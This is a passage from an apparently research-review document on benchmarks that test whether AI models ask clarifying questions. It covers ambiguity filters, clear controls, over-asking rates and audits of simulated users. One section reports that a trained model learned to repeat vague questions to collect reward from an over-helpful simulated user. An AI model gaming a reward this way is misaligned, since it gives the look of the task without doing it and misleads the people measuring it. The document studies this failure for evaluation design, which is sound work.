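Limiting the number of candidates keeps the test manageable. Three equally likely candidates carry log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty, so two well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to separate them. This assumes that the assistant can generate the candidates, which is hard when one of them is obscure, such as the Swiss sport Hornussen.

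Verification has two stages. In the first, independent annotators confirm that the target has every attribute mentioned and that no other answer fits both the question and the context. At least two annotators also paraphrase each question and check that the candidate answers stay the same, to make sure the ambiguity comes from missing information and not from the wording.

The second stage tests whether interaction is necessary. Annotators check the first five pages of Google results to confirm that a direct search doesn't answer the question. Then GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each try to answer it without asking anything. If at least two succeed, the annotators revise the question.

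The finished benchmark has 210 questions, about two-thirds in English and the rest in Chinese. In each round, an agent can search the web, ask a yes/no question or give its final answer. The main test allows ten rounds. A simulated user replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know" based on the hidden context. Of 17 models, mostly from 2025, GPT-5 did best, answering 13.73% of the questions correctly. The best result with the full context supplied was 71.50%, but it came from OpenAI's o3, so comparing GPT-5's own results with and without that context is cleaner.

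| What GPT-5 had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.62% |
| Search | 9.52% |
| Search and the option to ask | 13.73% |
| The option to ask, without search | 25.24% |
| The full context | 67.88% |

GPT-5 could find the answer in about two-thirds of cases once it had the missing facts, so its main difficulty was getting them. It did better at asking when it couldn't search, probably because it otherwise spent rounds searching for facts that only the user could supply.

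Deng and colleagues also forced models to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. They report that GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14% to 40% when it had to ask eight. The 14% comes from runs limited to five rounds, which would leave no room for eight questions. With 20 rounds and no required minimum, GPT-5 scored 20%, so the fairer comparison is between 20% and 40%. This is still a large gain, but the experiment used only 50 test questions, so it amounts to ten more correct answers.

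Other models gained less from being forced to ask questions, which only helps if a model can think of good ones. Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 18%, and GPT-4o-mini stayed at 6% or below despite asking an average of 11 to 17 questions. When asking was optional, GPT-4o-mini had already asked more than twice as many questions as GPT-5 but benefited much less from them.

### When a necessity test favours unusual users

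InteractComp's test of necessity, which seems to be the check that InfoQuest lacks, is biased against questions whose intended answer is easy to guess. It compares each model's guess with a single intended answer, so it can remove a perfectly ambiguous question because models guessed that answer.

Suppose a message has two equally likely readings and three models each guess one at random. At least two of them would pick the intended reading 50% of the time, so the rule would send back half of such messages. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, has a stricter rule. It runs ten attempts without the hidden context and rejects the question if two or more find the intended answer and reading. The table shows how often each rule would reject a question if the attempts are independent.

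| Chance that a guess matches the intended reading | Rejected by two of three | Rejected by two of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 25% | 16% | 76% |
| 10% | 3% | 26% |

The filter is most likely to keep questions whose intended reading is improbable. Asking is then very valuable to the imagined user, who wants Hornussen, but most people who described a sport in those terms would mean baseball. As Zhang and Choi found with AmbigQA, giving rare readings too much weight exaggerates the benefit of clarification. The filter also partly causes the low scores without interaction, especially GPT-5's, because GPT-5 was used to help select the questions.

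FinInteract's main example raises a different doubt, about whether the default reading is the one most people would choose. The question is about Meta's operating income. Wang and colleagues treat $62.87 billion, the figure for one division, as the default reading and $46.75 billion, the figure for the whole company, as the intended one. But most people who ask about a company's operating income surely mean the whole company. An assistant that gave that figure and also mentioned the division's would serve nearly everyone without asking a clarifying question. Across the dataset, annotators who saw only a question and the relevant passage chose the default reading 66% of the time, so the default is often not obvious.

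### Results for newer models

FinInteract has 173 questions in English and Chinese, and its simulated user gives the same three replies as InteractComp's. GPT-5 answered 20.2% of the questions correctly when it could ask for clarification, and 95.4% when it had the missing context. But when Wang and colleagues forced it into four rounds of clarification, its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

This is the opposite of what happened on InteractComp with the same model, so forcing a model to ask questions doesn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues suggest that models get lost in longer conversations. Another possible explanation is that the financial questions need fewer distinctions than identifying an obscure sport, so compulsory questions mostly add confusion.

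Newer models did better on FinInteract, but by less than their general progress would suggest. Among models that answered the full set, Qwen3.5-35B scored highest, with 28.9%. The highest score among all 16 models tested, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, was 44%, in a smaller pilot. For 11 of the 16, the option to ask questions brought no improvement over search alone. Many models asked about the right kind of ambiguity and still answered wrongly, so part of the difficulty is using what the user says.

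*When Search Agents Should Ask* introduced DiscoBench in June 2026, which places the ambiguity inside a longer search. Its 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, require several steps, and 463 of these steps contain an ambiguity or a factual error. The builders start with a chain of questions that has one answer. At some steps, they replace a distinguishing fact with a feature that several candidates share, such as the same author, and prepare a clue for the simulated user to reveal. A wrong guess at one step can misdirect the rest of the search.

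| Model | Original tasks | With a reminder that requests may be ambiguous | With the ambiguity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 74.4% |

These scores are well above InteractComp's, but the tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress since 2025. DiscoBench's simulated user also gives a useful clue instead of a yes or no.

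In DiscoBench, agents that searched and then asked a question got past 93.4% of the ambiguous steps on average, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed straight away and 51.9% for those that searched heavily before guessing. The agents decided when to ask, so some of the difference may reflect which steps they chose. Even so, repeated searching did not replace asking. Direct guessing also succeeded often enough that asking, though useful at these steps, was often not strictly necessary.

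Knowing when to ask and asking well turned out to be separate abilities. Qwen3.6-Max averaged only 0.07 questions per task, but nearly 95% of them addressed the right ambiguity. MiniMax M2.7 asked about nine times as often, and 79% of its questions addressed the right ambiguity.

### What the three-persona method could borrow

| Design | Record of the gap | Wording | Open-ended tasks | Main cost |
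|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-persona method | A model invents the gap after writing the message | Written by a model, often with an unexplained "this" | Yes | Model calls |
| VagueBench | A list of removed items | Real requests, shortened by a model | Yes | A large store of requests, of which 95% are unusable |
| LHAW | A list of removed items, tested by agents | Task instructions, sometimes with broken sentences | Only with a checkable end state | Repeated attempts by agents |
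| Wen and colleagues | The original question | Cuts modelled on people's own omissions | Yes | Conversation logs, scoring criteria and hand correction |
| InteractComp | Attributes withheld from the question | Long descriptions that read like riddles | No | Graduate students' time |
| DiscoBench | A prepared clue for each ambiguous step | Search questions with several steps | No | Nine people to write and check 211 tasks |

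The clearest advantage of withholding information is having a record of what the user wants, but that record is never complete. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), another test of search systems, 60–70% of questions drew the reply "unknown" when the system could ask only one. The stated intent didn't answer them, although some may have been sensible. VagueBench has the same limitation. An assistant that asked the diner in Palo Alto about food allergies would be told that the user had no particular preference, and the question would count as a wasted turn.

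*When and What to Ask* (2026) describes an automatic way to turn ordinary question–answer pairs into conversations with labelled gaps. Withholding can also be used for tasks other than factual questions. M R and colleagues hide details from complete descriptions of images, so that a model has to ask what the picture should contain. Their base model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, and a version trained with a patient simulated user recovered 78.2%.

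An advantage of the three-persona method over most of these designs is that each message could have come from either of two users. An assistant that always assumes the most popular details will sometimes be right by luck on VagueBench, but on InfoQuest an assumption that suits one user should fail the other if the two need different answers.

InteractComp's first step could be used to establish the difference between the two personas' requests in advance. A model would write a complete request for persona A and another for persona B, then build the opening message only from what the two requests share. The chef might ask how hot the oven should be for a custard and how long to bake it, while the chemist asks how hot to heat a solution and for how long. Both requests mention temperature and time, so the opening message can mention them. Everything else becomes the hidden context, and the complete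 requests can also serve as unambiguous controls.

The necessity test would also be useful, with one change to remove its bias. Three models would answer the opening message without asking anything, and a judge would check each reply against both hidden contexts. The message would fail only if at least two replies satisfied both users. A balanced message would pass, because a reply that guessed the chef's meaning would not help the chemist. The question about the significance of 1960 would probably fail.

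InfoQuest could run a second test that supplies the hidden context, as InteractComp and FinInteract do. This would expose requests that no assistant can fulfil and give an upper bound to compare with the score of a model that has to ask.

InfoQuest's checklist assesses the assistant's questions and advice together, while VagueBench's scoring rule would separate them. If each constraint were a separate item that the simulated user revealed only when the assistant asked about it, the benchmark could report how much the assistant found out separately from how good its advice was.

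The two tests of the messages would add little computation. Three models answering 500 messages would produce 1,500 replies, and having them answer again with each of the two hidden contexts would produce another 3,000. By comparison, InfoQuest's published results required 36,000 complete conversations.

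## Human review and clear controls

Language models told to write an ambiguous question often write one that only looks ambiguous. The clearest evidence is ClariEdge, a dataset that *A Small Model Asks Better* introduced in October 2026. Mistral-Large-3, a large open model, was given existing conversations between a user and an assistant. It had to end each one with a user question that could refer to any of several things in the conversation, so that the assistant couldn't tell which the user meant. It worked from a basic prompt on 793 conversations. On 228 longer ones, it also reasoned step by step, checked its own work and revised it. People then judged whether each question was really ambiguous.

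Many of the requests meant to be ambiguous were not. For example, "What are their capabilities?" came straight after an explanation of bots, so "their" could only mean the bots. In contrast, "Did he have a significant impact on the movement?" does need a clarifying question, because the conversation had introduced several Dadaist artists.

| Pattern | Question | Why it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun with one possible meaning | "What are their capabilities?" | The assistant has just explained what bots are |
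| A reference to something the user said | "When are the services of this division available?" | The user works in the Northeast division |
| A "which one" comparison | "Which one has the best battery life?" | The user wants all the products compared |
| An ordinary follow-up | "What's the cancellation policy?" | It applies to every option under discussion |
| A terse question | "Price?" | The user wants the price of each option |

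The last two rows assume that the assistant can cover every option in one reply, which is reasonable for two hotels but less so for twenty.

ClariEdge contains 821 of these hard clear examples, 1,071 ambiguous questions, and 2,000 ordinary clear ones. *A Small Model Asks Better* doesn't report what share of the generated questions were clear, but its test set gives a rough idea. Reviewers classed 79 of its 137 generated questions (58%) as clear. The team also collected extra examples of clear patterns, which may have raised that share.

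Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 test questions to see how far they agreed. They gave the same label to 76, or 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance, which would have been about 60% here:

κ = (0.95 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.875.

The kappa of 0.875 is high (1 is perfect agreement), partly because half of the 80 questions were easy to judge as clear, such as "What is the capital of France?" All four disagreements were among the 20 hard clear questions, where the researchers agreed only 80% of the time. Few of InfoQuest's messages would be easy to judge, so agreement between people reviewing them would more realistically be about 80%.

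### What reviewers check

RegretBench (Ta et al.) reused an existing question only if a reader could see the ambiguity in its wording, no interpretation overwhelmingly dominated, short labels could separate the interpretations, and the answer depended on which one the user meant. It excluded "What is Neymar known for?" because almost everyone who asks means the footballer, and a question about the profession of Edward Andrews because nothing in it suggests that there is more than one. It kept "What did Bernoulli discover?" because several notable scientists share the name.

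After filtering, Ta and colleagues used 4,836 of 7,220 questions from AmbigDocs, a collection built around names that several things share, and 1,451 of 2,000 from another collection of ambiguous questions. Some of the rejected questions had other faults, such as answers that the source didn't support. Even so, a label of "ambiguous" in an existing dataset is weak evidence that an assistant should ask a clarifying question.

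The filter fails to test whether a single reply could cover all the readings. For example, a short paragraph on the main Bernoullis would probably satisfy most people who asked what Bernoulli discovered.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests how models decide whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service, ask the user for a missing value or admit that they can't help. To produce incomplete requests, the researchers picked one value the tool requires and had a language model rewrite a complete request without it. They skipped tools with only one required value, because removing it leaves an almost empty request such as "What is the current stock price?"

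After each revision of their prompts, Ross and colleagues inspected 50 questions of each generated type, using a checklist of errors from earlier versions. In the final check, they found nine faulty questions among the 50 that no available tool could answer and none among the 50 that needed a follow-up question, so 91% of all 100 were sound. The final question quality they report, 82%, is misleading because it covers only the unanswerable questions. Four of the nine faulty questions used "the" to refer to something the user had never mentioned, which is the same fault as InfoQuest's unexplained "this".

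Even with no faults found in 50 questions, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 6%. The checklist was also easier to pass than Ta and colleagues' filter, because it covered whether a value was missing but not whether the model could safely assume one.

That question is central to the validation of another benchmark for AI agents. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, deleted one detail from each task and had 83 annotators check a random sample of 200 examples. The annotators confirmed that:

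- the shortened request differed from the original only by the deleted detail;
- nobody could complete the task without clarification;
- the clarifying question asked for something that only the user could supply;
- the user's answer fully resolved the task.

Examples that failed a check went to a second review, where the researchers corrected or discarded them. Sehwag and colleagues don't report how many failed, so we can't tell from this exercise how reliable the generator was. One published example also looks doubtful. It shortens "When is my next Yoga Class?" to "When is my next Class?", but an agent with access to the user's calendar could answer with the next class of any kind.

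A practical test can replace some of these opinions. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfuseBench, which separates ambiguity from missing documents and lack of ability as causes of failure. For most of its ambiguous queries, GPT-4o made a clear query vague and wrote the matching clarification. The query counted as ambiguous if a model failed on the vague version and succeeded once it had the clarification. Requiring success with the clarification rules out queries that the model couldn't have answered anyway. The failure requirement is less reliable because, as with InteractComp's verification, a lucky guess can make an ambiguous query look clear.

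### One review procedure

These checks catch different faults, and together they make a workable procedure for reviewing messages written with the three-persona method. Two reviewers would separately judge the wording and the likely readings before seeing the hidden contexts, because knowing what is missing makes any gap look more important.

| Step | Reject or repair the message if | Source of the check |
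|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the message alone | It contains an unexplained "this" or "the", or announces that something is missing | Ross and colleagues |
| 2. List the likely readings | One reading dominates, or there is only one | Ta and colleagues |
| 3. Compare the message with the personas | A or B wouldn't send it, or C would | InfoQuest's prompt |
| 4. Ask who has the missing fact | The assistant could look it up or safely assume it | Sehwag and colleagues |
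| 5. Write the best reply possible without asking | It satisfies both A and B | Decision theory |
| 6. Add the missing fact and reply again | The new reply still fails | Liu and colleagues |

The repaired message about 1960, "Which event from 1960 should I open with?", is worded naturally and doesn't refer to anything unexplained. Several subjects are plausible, none is much more likely than the others, and only the user knows which one is meant. The teacher planning a lesson on African independence and the radio presenter planning a show about pop music could both send it, but the historian of the 1840s wouldn't.

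The message fails at step 5 because a list with one event per subject could include both Harold Macmillan's "wind of change" speech for the teacher and Elvis Presley's return from the army for the presenter. A clarifying question would save them a few lines of reading at most.

In a better version, the user asks for something that would take a lot of work to produce for every subject, such as "Can you write me a two-minute introduction to 1960?" A general introduction that mixed decolonisation, pop music and Kennedy's election would suit neither user, and a separate script for each subject would be tedious to read. Once the assistant knows the script is for a lesson on African independence, it can write a good one. This version passes all six steps. It is still a fairly gentle test, because a presenter who got the wrong script could reply "I meant the music" and lose only a little time.

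If each review took five minutes, two reviewers would need a combined 83 hours or so to each check all 500 of InfoQuest's messages. Checking a sample would take less time, but it would only provide an estimate of the number of faulty messages and would leave most of them in the dataset.

### Why the ask rate needs clear controls

A test needs clear messages as controls. With only ambiguous messages, however well made, the test can't distinguish an assistant that recognizes ambiguity from one that asks about everything.

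We can illustrate the effect on users with the values from the earlier worked example, where a correct answer is worth 1, a generic answer to an ambiguous message is worth 0.6, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Suppose the assistant can't cover several readings in one answer, and one message in five is ambiguous. The ask rates below are invented.

| Assistant | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear | Difference | Average value per message |
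|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Asks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.91 |
| Asks selectively | 70% | 10% | 60 points | 0.95 |

If a test contained only ambiguous messages, an assistant that always asks clarifying questions would rank first, even though it serves users worst. Always asking is better than never asking only if more than a quarter of messages are ambiguous, and Herlihy and colleagues classed slightly less than a quarter of real queries as critically underspecified.

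Because clear messages are much more common than ambiguous ones, more than a third of the selective assistant's questions would still be unnecessary. In 1,000 messages, it would ask for clarification on 140 of the 200 ambiguous ones and 80 of the 800 clear ones. A benchmark should therefore report the two ask rates separately, along with an estimate of how common ambiguous messages are in real use.

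When2Call shows the difference controls make. The table gives the share of requests for which each model chose a follow-up question over the other prepared replies.

| Model | A required value is missing | The request is complete | No available tool can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% | 13% | 46% |
| xLAM 7B | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | under 1% | 9% |

On incomplete requests alone, Qwen and xLAM look almost equally good, but on complete requests xLAM asks needless questions more than twice as often as Qwen. The last column covers requests the assistant can't fulfill, a control that most tests lack. No answer from the user would help in these cases, yet both models preferred to ask in nearly half of them. InfoQuest's message about "that time we were together" would make a good control of this sort.

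In ConfuseBench, Liu and colleagues had models say whether a difficulty came from an ambiguous query, missing documents or their own limits. Llama 3 70B correctly identified 97% of the ambiguous queries, but only 39% of the queries it called ambiguous really were. Since 250 of the benchmark's 650 queries are ambiguous, or 38%, calling every query ambiguous would have given nearly the same result. In one example of such a mistake, a user wants the best yoga class in New York, the search returns a document about classes in London, and the model asks whether the user means London. The request was clear, so the model should have searched again.

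### Easy and hard controls

Controls that are too easy can hide over-asking. *A Small Model Asks Better* tested this by training IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro with and without the hard clear examples. The table shows the share of questions each model classified correctly. The GPT models were instructed to either write a clarifying question or reply "CLEAR", so the results measure judgement more than a habit of asking.

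| Model | Ambiguous | Ordinary clear | Hard clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro, full training | 84.6% | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro, no hard clear examples | 97.1% | 97.5% | 35.4% |

When trained without the hard examples, Granite wrongly called nearly two-thirds of the hard clear questions ambiguous, but this error barely showed up on the ordinary clear questions. On a test with only ambiguous and ordinary clear questions, this version would have scored 97%, ahead of the better, fully trained version at 94%.

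GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly all the ambiguous questions but also flagged about half of the hard clear ones as ambiguous. GPT-4o, an older model, made the opposite mistake and missed about half of the ambiguous questions. A larger or newer model is evidently not always better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

ClariEdge's hard controls depend on earlier conversation, which InfoQuest's opening messages don't have. A hard control for an opening message would be a request that sounds incomplete but has the same answer for everyone, such as "How do I convert this from Fahrenheit to Celsius?", since the formula is the same whatever "this" is.

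InfoQuest also needs matched controls, such as complete versions of the chef's and the chemist's requests. If an assistant asked a clarifying question about the vague message but answered both complete ones, the missing information would be the most likely reason it asked.

If every clear control were much longer than the ambiguous messages, an assistant could score well by asking a question whenever a message was short. Sehwag and colleagues largely avoided this problem, since their original requests average 31.4 words and the shortened ones 27.8. For InfoQuest's one-sentence messages, the simplest safeguard would be to include some short clear requests and some long ambiguous ones.

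### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie reported in May 2026 that models often recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Clear controls also change how to read this finding. Their AmbigQA sample had 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. The table compares how five of the ten models responded when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous and when simply given the question. It includes only the runs without Wikipedia passages.

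| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o identified more of the ambiguous questions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also called most of the clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished the two kinds better, with a gap of 24 points between the rates at which it called ambiguous and clear questions ambiguous, compared with 18 for GPT-4o. The instructions probably encouraged false alarms because they defined ambiguity broadly. They included, among other things, any question that could refer to different periods or contexts, and a reader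 looking for that can find it in almost any question.

AmbigQA also contains rewrites of its ambiguous questions, each specific enough to have one meaning, which serve as matched controls. GPT-4o called about 65% of the rewrites ambiguous, compared with 80% of the originals, so removing the ambiguity changed its judgement surprisingly little. Some rewrites may still be imprecise, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 65%.

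Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, so its high ask rate doesn't show that it noticed the ambiguity. Sonnet asked about half as often as Haiku on ambiguous questions and almost never on clear ones. Its requests for clarification were better targeted, but it still didn't ask about nearly 98% of the ambiguous questions.

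All ten models are old for late 2026, so their exact rates may not hold for current models. VagueBench's results for newer models suggest that the tendency not to ask clarifying questions has not disappeared.

### Premature answers and redundant questions

An assistant can satisfy the ask rate by asking one question, then answer without most of the information it needs. *When and What to Ask* presented AskBench in February 2026 to measure what the assistant does after that first question. A language model removes details from questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning, and lists each removed detail as a checkpoint. The assistant normally has three turns and must answer on the last. A judge model tracks which checkpoints the user has resolved and plays the user when the assistant asks a question.

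Coverage is the share of final answers that came after the user had resolved every checkpoint. The remaining answers were premature. The redundant questioning rate is the share of conversations in which the assistant asked at least one question after it had everything it needed.

AskBench's questions are all incomplete, so they can't show whether an assistant asks unnecessary questions about complete requests. To test this, *When and What to Ask* uses IN3, a 2024 collection of tasks for AI agents, each labeled as vague or clear. The paper reports the share of vague tasks on which the assistant asked a question and the share of clear tasks it answered directly.

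| Model | AskBench: correct | AskBench: premature | AskBench: redundant questions | IN3: asked on vague tasks | IN3: answered clear tasks directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 88.2% | 0.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 78.6% | 0.3% | 64.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to ask | 61.5% | 32.1% | 3.0% | 94.1% | 62.5% |

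"Premature" is too strong a word for many of these answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro collected all the missing details in about 12% of conversations but answered correctly in 57%, so at least 44% of its conversations ended in a correct answer without every detail. Many of the questions were multiple choice, which makes an informed guess easier. Also, in a review of 50 of the shortened questions, most passed for natural wording and a complete list of checkpoints, but there were borderline cases where the missing information didn't decide the answer.

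The redundancy measure undercounts needless questions because it counts them only after the user has resolved every checkpoint. A model that rarely gets that far can hardly score badly, which partly explains the perfect scores of Gemini and GPT-4.1. An assistant could also ask two useless questions and then answer wrongly without raising its redundancy rate.

Training cut Qwen's premature answers by more than half and nearly doubled its accuracy. On IN3, the trained model asked about almost every vague task, but the share of clear tasks it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. The size of this drop is uncertain because the sample seems tiny. Every IN3 figure is a multiple of 1/17 or 1/8, which suggests 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones. If so, the drop is three tasks, and a 95% confidence interval for the new rate would run from about 24% to 91%. With 500 clear controls and an ask rate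 near 10%, the margin of error would be under three percentage points.

The set-up affected the IN3 results too. In a stricter version with only two turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked clarifying questions about 71% of the vague tasks and still answered every clear one directly. It could evidently tell vague tasks from clear ones much better than its 11.8% suggests.

Qwen's training probably explains its over-asking. Every training request had missing details, so the model never saw one where a direct answer was best, and it lost two points whenever it answered at an intermediate turn. By contrast, 2,542 of the 3,509 examples in ClariEdge's training set are clear. The best model trained on it, Granite 4.1 3B, correctly did not ask for clarification on 99.5% of ordinary clear questions and 96.2% of hard clear ones.

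## Audits of simulated users

A good opening message can still make a poor test if the simulated user answers the assistant's questions badly. Suppose the chef asks about "the right temperature and timing for this", and the hidden context describes a custard for forty guests and an oven that runs hot. The simulated user might mention the custard before the assistant has asked anything, much as InfoQuest's influencer gave away hidden facts in reply to lists of advice. It might reveal another fact in reply to a generic question such as "Anything else?" It might fail to say that the oven runs hot when the assistant asks about the equipment, though a person would. Or it might invent a fact, such as a fan setting that isn't in the hidden context.

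A simulated user that volunteers facts or rewards empty questions makes an assistant look better at asking than it is. If the user withholds facts, the assistant looks worse than it is, and if the user invents a fact, that can lead the assistant to an answer that the judge marks wrong.

### How often simulated users make mistakes

In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, an AI agent handles airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for mobile phones and measured how often the simulated customer made errors. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and two people reviewed each conversation.

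| Task | Conversations | Customer made an error | Error made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Phone support | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Most of the airline and retail errors were harmless to the task. Of the 47 airline errors, 19 broke a rule about the structure of the conversation, 15 involved invented or misstated details, 11 left out a constraint, and 2 ended the conversation too early. Barres and colleagues consider invented details typically benign because the agent can recover from them. Invented details would do more harm in a test of clarifying questions, where the score depends on whether the assistant learned the truth about the user.

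The simulated phone-support customer has a mock phone with 30 functions. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer checks the phone and reports the result. The customer made eight errors in this task, all by ending the conversation early rather than by inventing information. Barres and colleagues credit the design, which leaves the customer less to make up. The drop in total errors is too large to be chance, but three fatal errors in 50 conversations are too few to show that fatal errors became rarer.

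InfoQuest could borrow the idea by storing each user's facts in a table that the simulated user has to consult. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming tasks, goes further and replaces the simulated user's language model with a rule-based script written from human annotations. The script always gives the same answer to the same question, so comparisons between models are repeatable. But it can handle only the questions its writers anticipated, and open-ended advice produces far more unanticipated questions than programming does.

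### A simulated user that rewarded empty questions

These faults matter more in training, because a model can learn to exploit them. Deng and colleagues encountered this problem in their ICML 2026 study of information gain. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to question τ-bench's customers on behalf of the agent. To approximate expected information gain, they rewarded the rise in the model's average log-probability for the customer's true goal after each exchange.

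In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. The assistant received a reward of 0.65 for asking how the customer wanted to pay, which led the customer to give a gift card number, and −0.05 for asking the customer to confirm the exchange, which produced no new information. The customer's answer about payment also repeated the size, colour and material of both pairs, which may explain part of the higher reward.

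The reward depends on what the simulated customer says, so a sufficiently helpful customer makes any question look informative. τ-bench's standard instructions tell the customer to reveal information gradually. In preliminary experiments, the customer responded to "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its goal. The model quickly began asking vague questions like this one repeatedly, and received high rewards without working out what information was missing.

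For training, Deng and colleagues replaced this simulated customer with a stricter one that reveals facts about the task only when a question is specific and relevant. It answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the model to be more specific. They used the standard customer for testing.

| Who asks the questions | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
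|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Model trained on a judge's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Model trained on the goal's probability after the answer | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Model trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The model trained on information gain asked the fewest questions and had the best results, though it tied for first on retail. Compared with asking nothing, it gained only about two of the 115 retail tasks and one or two of the 50 airline tasks. There was little room for a larger gain, because the agent completed only 20% of retail tasks and 16% of airline tasks even when the customer stated the whole goal at the start. The trained model raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%.

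These runs compare rewards, not simulated users. Deng and colleagues don't report a full training run with the cooperative customer, so the table can't show how much the strict customer contributed. The evidence for its contribution is their description of the preliminary experiments, which is believable but includes no numbers.

### Auditing the replies

M R and colleagues used similar rules for the simulated user in their October 2026 image-generation study. The simulated user answers only what the assistant asked, chooses the most relevant item if the question covers several, and responds to an open-ended question with "Ask me about one specific thing." The researchers then audited 667 of the simulated user's answers to each of two trained assistants. One assistant had trained with a patient user who answered every question, and the other with an impatient user who might stop at any point.

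| | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed details that the assistant asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Revealed details that the assistant asked for only by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Revealed details that the user volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Answers that revealed two or more hidden details | 31% | 20% |
| Answers that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |

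Asking by topic means naming an object but not the property being sought. In one test picture, the hidden details of a caution sign were its weathered surface, its black outline, and its drawing of a horse and buggy facing right. A question such as "What does the sign look like?" could elicit all three.

M R and colleagues conclude that the assistants mostly recovered details by asking for them, and the simulated user's low rate of volunteering details supports this. But nearly a third of the answers to the first assistant gave more than the intended one detail. If the user answers broad questions with several details, training that rewards recovered details favours broad questions, and the trained assistants' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's. The audit didn't cover the untrained model, so it can't show whether training increased the number of multi-detail answers.

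Broad questions aren't necessarily a trick, since a person asked what a sign looks like would probably mention several features, and the benefits of the training carried over to 76 real people. A bigger weakness of the audit is that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was both the simulated user and the judge, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) had people check the simulated user in *MultiVerse*, a benchmark of office and personal tasks that involve several online services. The reviewers found no breach of the user's rules in 97 of 100 conversations. That is a much better result than for τ-bench's simulated customer, but the *MultiVerse* user has much less to do. It typically holds one hidden fact, such as the new time for a family dinner, and declines questions about anything else. In 29.5% of attempts at the tasks designed around missing information,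 the agent never consulted the user.

A clean record of this sort means that the simulated user obeyed its instructions, but a person might have replied differently.

### Varying the user instead of the goal

*PersonaChatBench* (October 2026) keeps each task fixed and changes the user's needs and manner, unlike InfoQuest, which changes the goal behind a fixed opening message. The 806 tasks in *PersonaChatBench* cover health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. In the health tasks, every version of a patient has the same medical history, but one is well informed and forthcoming while another is private, short of time and new to the subject.

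In every domain except mathematics, the different users share the opening question and the assistant's first reply, so the design can't show whether an assistant asks clarifying questions at the outset. It does show how much the user's manner affects what the assistant learns later. When the patient was forthcoming, all 20 models tested covered more of what a medical consultation should include. The average gap was 7 points out of 100, and the gap in the number of patient facts obtained was 16 points. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5's coverage rose from 55 to 90 when the informed patient volunteered examination findings, blood tests and an MRI result that the private patient had withheld.

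This is a useful measure of how far a talkative simulated user can inflate a score. The health results also show that an assistant can be very responsive without gathering much information:

| Model | Coverage of consultation points | Satisfaction of needs the patient expressed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 62.3 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.9 | 91.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 45.7 | 83.1 |
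| GPT-6 Sol | 41.0 | 98.5 |

GPT-6 Sol did almost everything its patients asked for but covered the fewest needs overall of these five models. A test that scored only the needs patients expressed would rank it near the top.

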